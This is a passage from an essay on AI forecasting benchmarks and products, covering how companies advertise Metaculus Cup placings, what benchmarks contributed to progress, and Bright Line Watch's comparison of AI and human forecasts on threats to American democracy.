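Companies can also use a good ranking to win customers. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report on American democracy by a group of political scientists, includes forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch and introduces each company by citing a high place in the Metaculus Cup. FutureSearch, for example, was 6th in the summer 2026 Cup on 19 August, with the Cup still under way. None of the companies could have shown a comparable record on long-range questions about American democracy, because few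 such questions have resolved.

The three placings come from three different seasons. A company that enters many tournaments will probably do well in one and can then advertise that result. Bright Line Watch reduced this problem by also reporting where the other companies placed in the later two seasons. A buyer who sees only a company's website may not get that comparison.

The rankings also don't cover everything these companies sell. According to Alexander, all three offer conditional forecasts, such as what would happen under a new policy, which have been harder for models than the ordinary questions that make up most of the Cup. A customer who uses the Cup rankings to choose a company for conditional forecasts is assuming that the skill carries over.

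These products also show that companies will build forecasting tools if they think customers want them, even without a leading benchmark to win. But customers lack good evidence that the tools work.

xAI and Google DeepMind, which develop large AI models, have also entered ForecastBench. xAI built a forecasting system around its model instead of submitting a chatbot's answers, so at least some of its staff either worked on forecasting because of the benchmark or used it to test work they were already doing. Finnveden had hoped AI companies would make such efforts, but he also wanted them to use the forecasts in their own decisions, and a leaderboard entry doesn't show whether they do.

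### Whether the work would have happened anyway

The main rival explanation for the progress is that general-purpose models have improved. Metaculus has repeatedly found that the choice of model matters more than the software around it, and AI companies improve their models for many reasons besides forecasting. The Autocast contest of 2022 failed to produce a good forecaster despite its large prize pool, most likely because the models available then were too weak.

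Metaculus and Alexander estimate that specialized systems are six to nine months ahead of ordinary models, so without such systems, the same accuracy would probably have come that much later. This is a rough upper limit on what the benchmarks contributed through scaffolds, because some people would have built scaffolds anyway. It excludes any effect on the models themselves. If xAI or Google DeepMind has trained models to forecast better because of ForecastBench, some of the progress in ordinary models is also due to benchmarks.

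A gain of six to nine months is small by Finnveden's standard for lasting improvements, and it fits his worry that larger commercial efforts would swamp this kind of work. The gain may still matter if AI is advancing quickly and someone uses the forecasts during those months.

Trading profits also give people a reason to build forecasting systems, even without benchmarks. Preseen's founder says its AI made $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, more than 11 times what Metaculus pays out in prizes in a year. But trading profits don't explain why companies publish their forecasts or enter tournaments, since rivals who learn their methods can compete for the same money. Benchmarks give companies a reason to make their ability public, and they let outsiders check it. Without them, the evidence that AI had caught up with top human forecasters would be mostly founders' claims about their profits.

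The benchmarks therefore probably led to the hobbyists' work, the public entries and much of what outsiders know about AI forecasting, but they are unlikely to have caused most of its improvement.

### What persuades people

Finnveden's doubt about whether forecasting results change minds gets some support from the case of de Neufville, who follows the field closely. In 2025, de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. A year later he wrote that this was "clearly no longer the case", because they could solve important open problems in mathematics. He also cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as evidence that AI was close to the best human forecasters, so forecasting results were only part of what convinced him.

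Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 account begins with trading profits and then turns to Metaculus's results. Scott Alexander writes that, in retrospect, one should have expected to see large profits when AI overtook human forecasters. Good Judgment bases its doubts about AI partly on its own client work. Good Judgment and de Neufville both have commercial interests in how AI compares with human forecasters, but they and Alexander all gave weight to evidence other than a forecasting benchmark, much as Finnveden feared.

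### Bright Line Watch's use of AI forecasts

Bright Line Watch has surveyed political scientists about American democracy since 2017. In December 2025 it launched a tournament on Metaculus with 39 questions about threats to democracy, such as whether the president would pardon at least ten associates. Forecasters answer each question separately for 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. In summer 2026 the group asked 568 political scientists about six of the questions and published their forecasts alongside those of the Metaculus community and the three AI companies.

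The AI forecasters turned out to be useful for noticing that a question's criteria had already been met, which benchmarks don't measure. One question was whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign, and a candidacy soon after leaving the service also counted. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress on 20 January 2026, less than six months after her active service ended. Before the question was resolved, Preseen gave the event a 100% chance and FutureSearch 99%, and both pointed to her candidacy. Metaculus forecasters missed it and were still giving the event a 7% chance when Metaculus resolved the question as Yes.

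FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled a second question. On a third, about mergers, the past cases that Preseen and FutureSearch cited led Metaculus to examine the criteria. It found that they misdescribed the roles of two government agencies and depended on information that wasn't public, and it annulled the question. On four other questions, one or both companies gave a high probability because of past events that Bright Line Watch didn't think met the criteria:

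| Question for 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Resolved Yes |
| Agency gives a $100 million benefit after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Resolved Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Left open |
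| Justice Department announces a case against a leading opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Left open |
| Administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Left open |
| Official orders police not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Left open |

The AI forecasters' evidence therefore led to a change on three of the seven questions. That rate is useful for someone checking a tournament, because a person can look up each claim in a few minutes, but it is too low for someone who takes the probabilities at face value. A reader who trusted Preseen's 98% on the state laws would have been almost certain that something had happened when the organisers thought it hadn't.

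The questions were settled because of the evidence. Without it, a 99% forecast so far from the crowd's would have looked like a mistake. The companies' rankings may have helped get them into the report, but anyone could check Lacore's candidacy without knowing FutureSearch's tournament record.

These disputes over past events make the AI and human forecasts look less alike than they are. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts was 0.30 for 2025–2026, but 0.88 for 2027–2028, which has not started yet. Some of that later agreement comes from events, such as mass pardons, that already happened in the first period and that both groups expect to happen again. Without the questions about such events, the correlation for 2027–2028 was 0.65.

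The AI forecasters also disagreed with one another. Preseen gave a 27% chance that at least two judges or legislators would be victims of murder or attempted murder in 2027–2028, while Mantic gave 50% and FutureSearch 87%. Someone using only one of these systems would get a precise number without seeing how much it depended on which company they chose. The companies made their forecasts on different dates, which may explain some of the smaller differences.

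Bright Line Watch is building the kind of public record that Finnveden wanted. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes each company's reasoning and keeps resolved and annulled questions visible. The first comparison of forecasts with an outcome will come at the end of 2026. Metaculus forecasters expected the political scientists to rate American democracy at 51 out of 100 then, while Mantic and FutureSearch both expected 56. The political scientists rated it 60 in July.

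### Whether cheap forecasts will affect decisions

Bright Line Watch's work is research, and it is harder to show that forecasts change what governments or companies do. Astral Codex Ten argues that even human superforecasters have had few users. Hiring them can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so only a few institutions do it, for a few very important questions. Google DeepMind, for example, asked superforecasters about the risks of one of its models. Public tournaments and markets are free to read, but they often don't cover the question a decision depends on. They also reward only accuracy, so forecasters have little reason to explain their reasoning to the person making the decision.

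AI changes the cost. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to forecast whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and it listed 212 sources. Suppose a foundation is considering a $50,000 grant, and a forecast has a one in 50 chance of stopping it from wasting the money. The forecast is then worth

0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

That is far too little to pay for a team of superforecasters, but 125 times the price of the AI forecast. Many more decisions are of this size than are important enough for a human team. If AI forecasts come to matter, they may matter first in ordinary decisions that nobody reports.

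Alexander gives other reasons why people may accept forecasts from AI more readily than from humans. People often object that an 11% chance sounds too precise to be real, but they expect precise numbers from a machine. A company's AI can also build a reputation that everyone can use, while a famous forecaster has time for only a few clients. Unlike traders in a prediction market, an AI forecaster has no stake in how a question is worded.

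Alexander doubts that people would follow good advice just because it came from an AI. Governments already keep many policies that hardly any informed person defends, and people who work in technology repeat false claims that a chatbot would correct in a moment. Alexander himself was reluctant to accept the AI forecasts about a US-China treaty. Making forecasts cheaper would not solve this problem. He also makes a more hopeful argument, that experts lost public trust after some bad mistakes around 2020 and AI forecasters could slowly gain it through years of good predictions.

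Finnveden expected more friction in working with governments than with others, and tentatively advised developers to improve their systems outside government first. Alexander also thinks politicians are hard to convince. He expects effective altruists and rationalists to be easier to convince. These two overlapping movements take forecasts seriously and do much of the work on AI safety. AI forecasts could quickly influence their decisions about grants and policy, but many of those decisions depend on how fast AI will improve, which AI forecasters have so far tended to underestimate.
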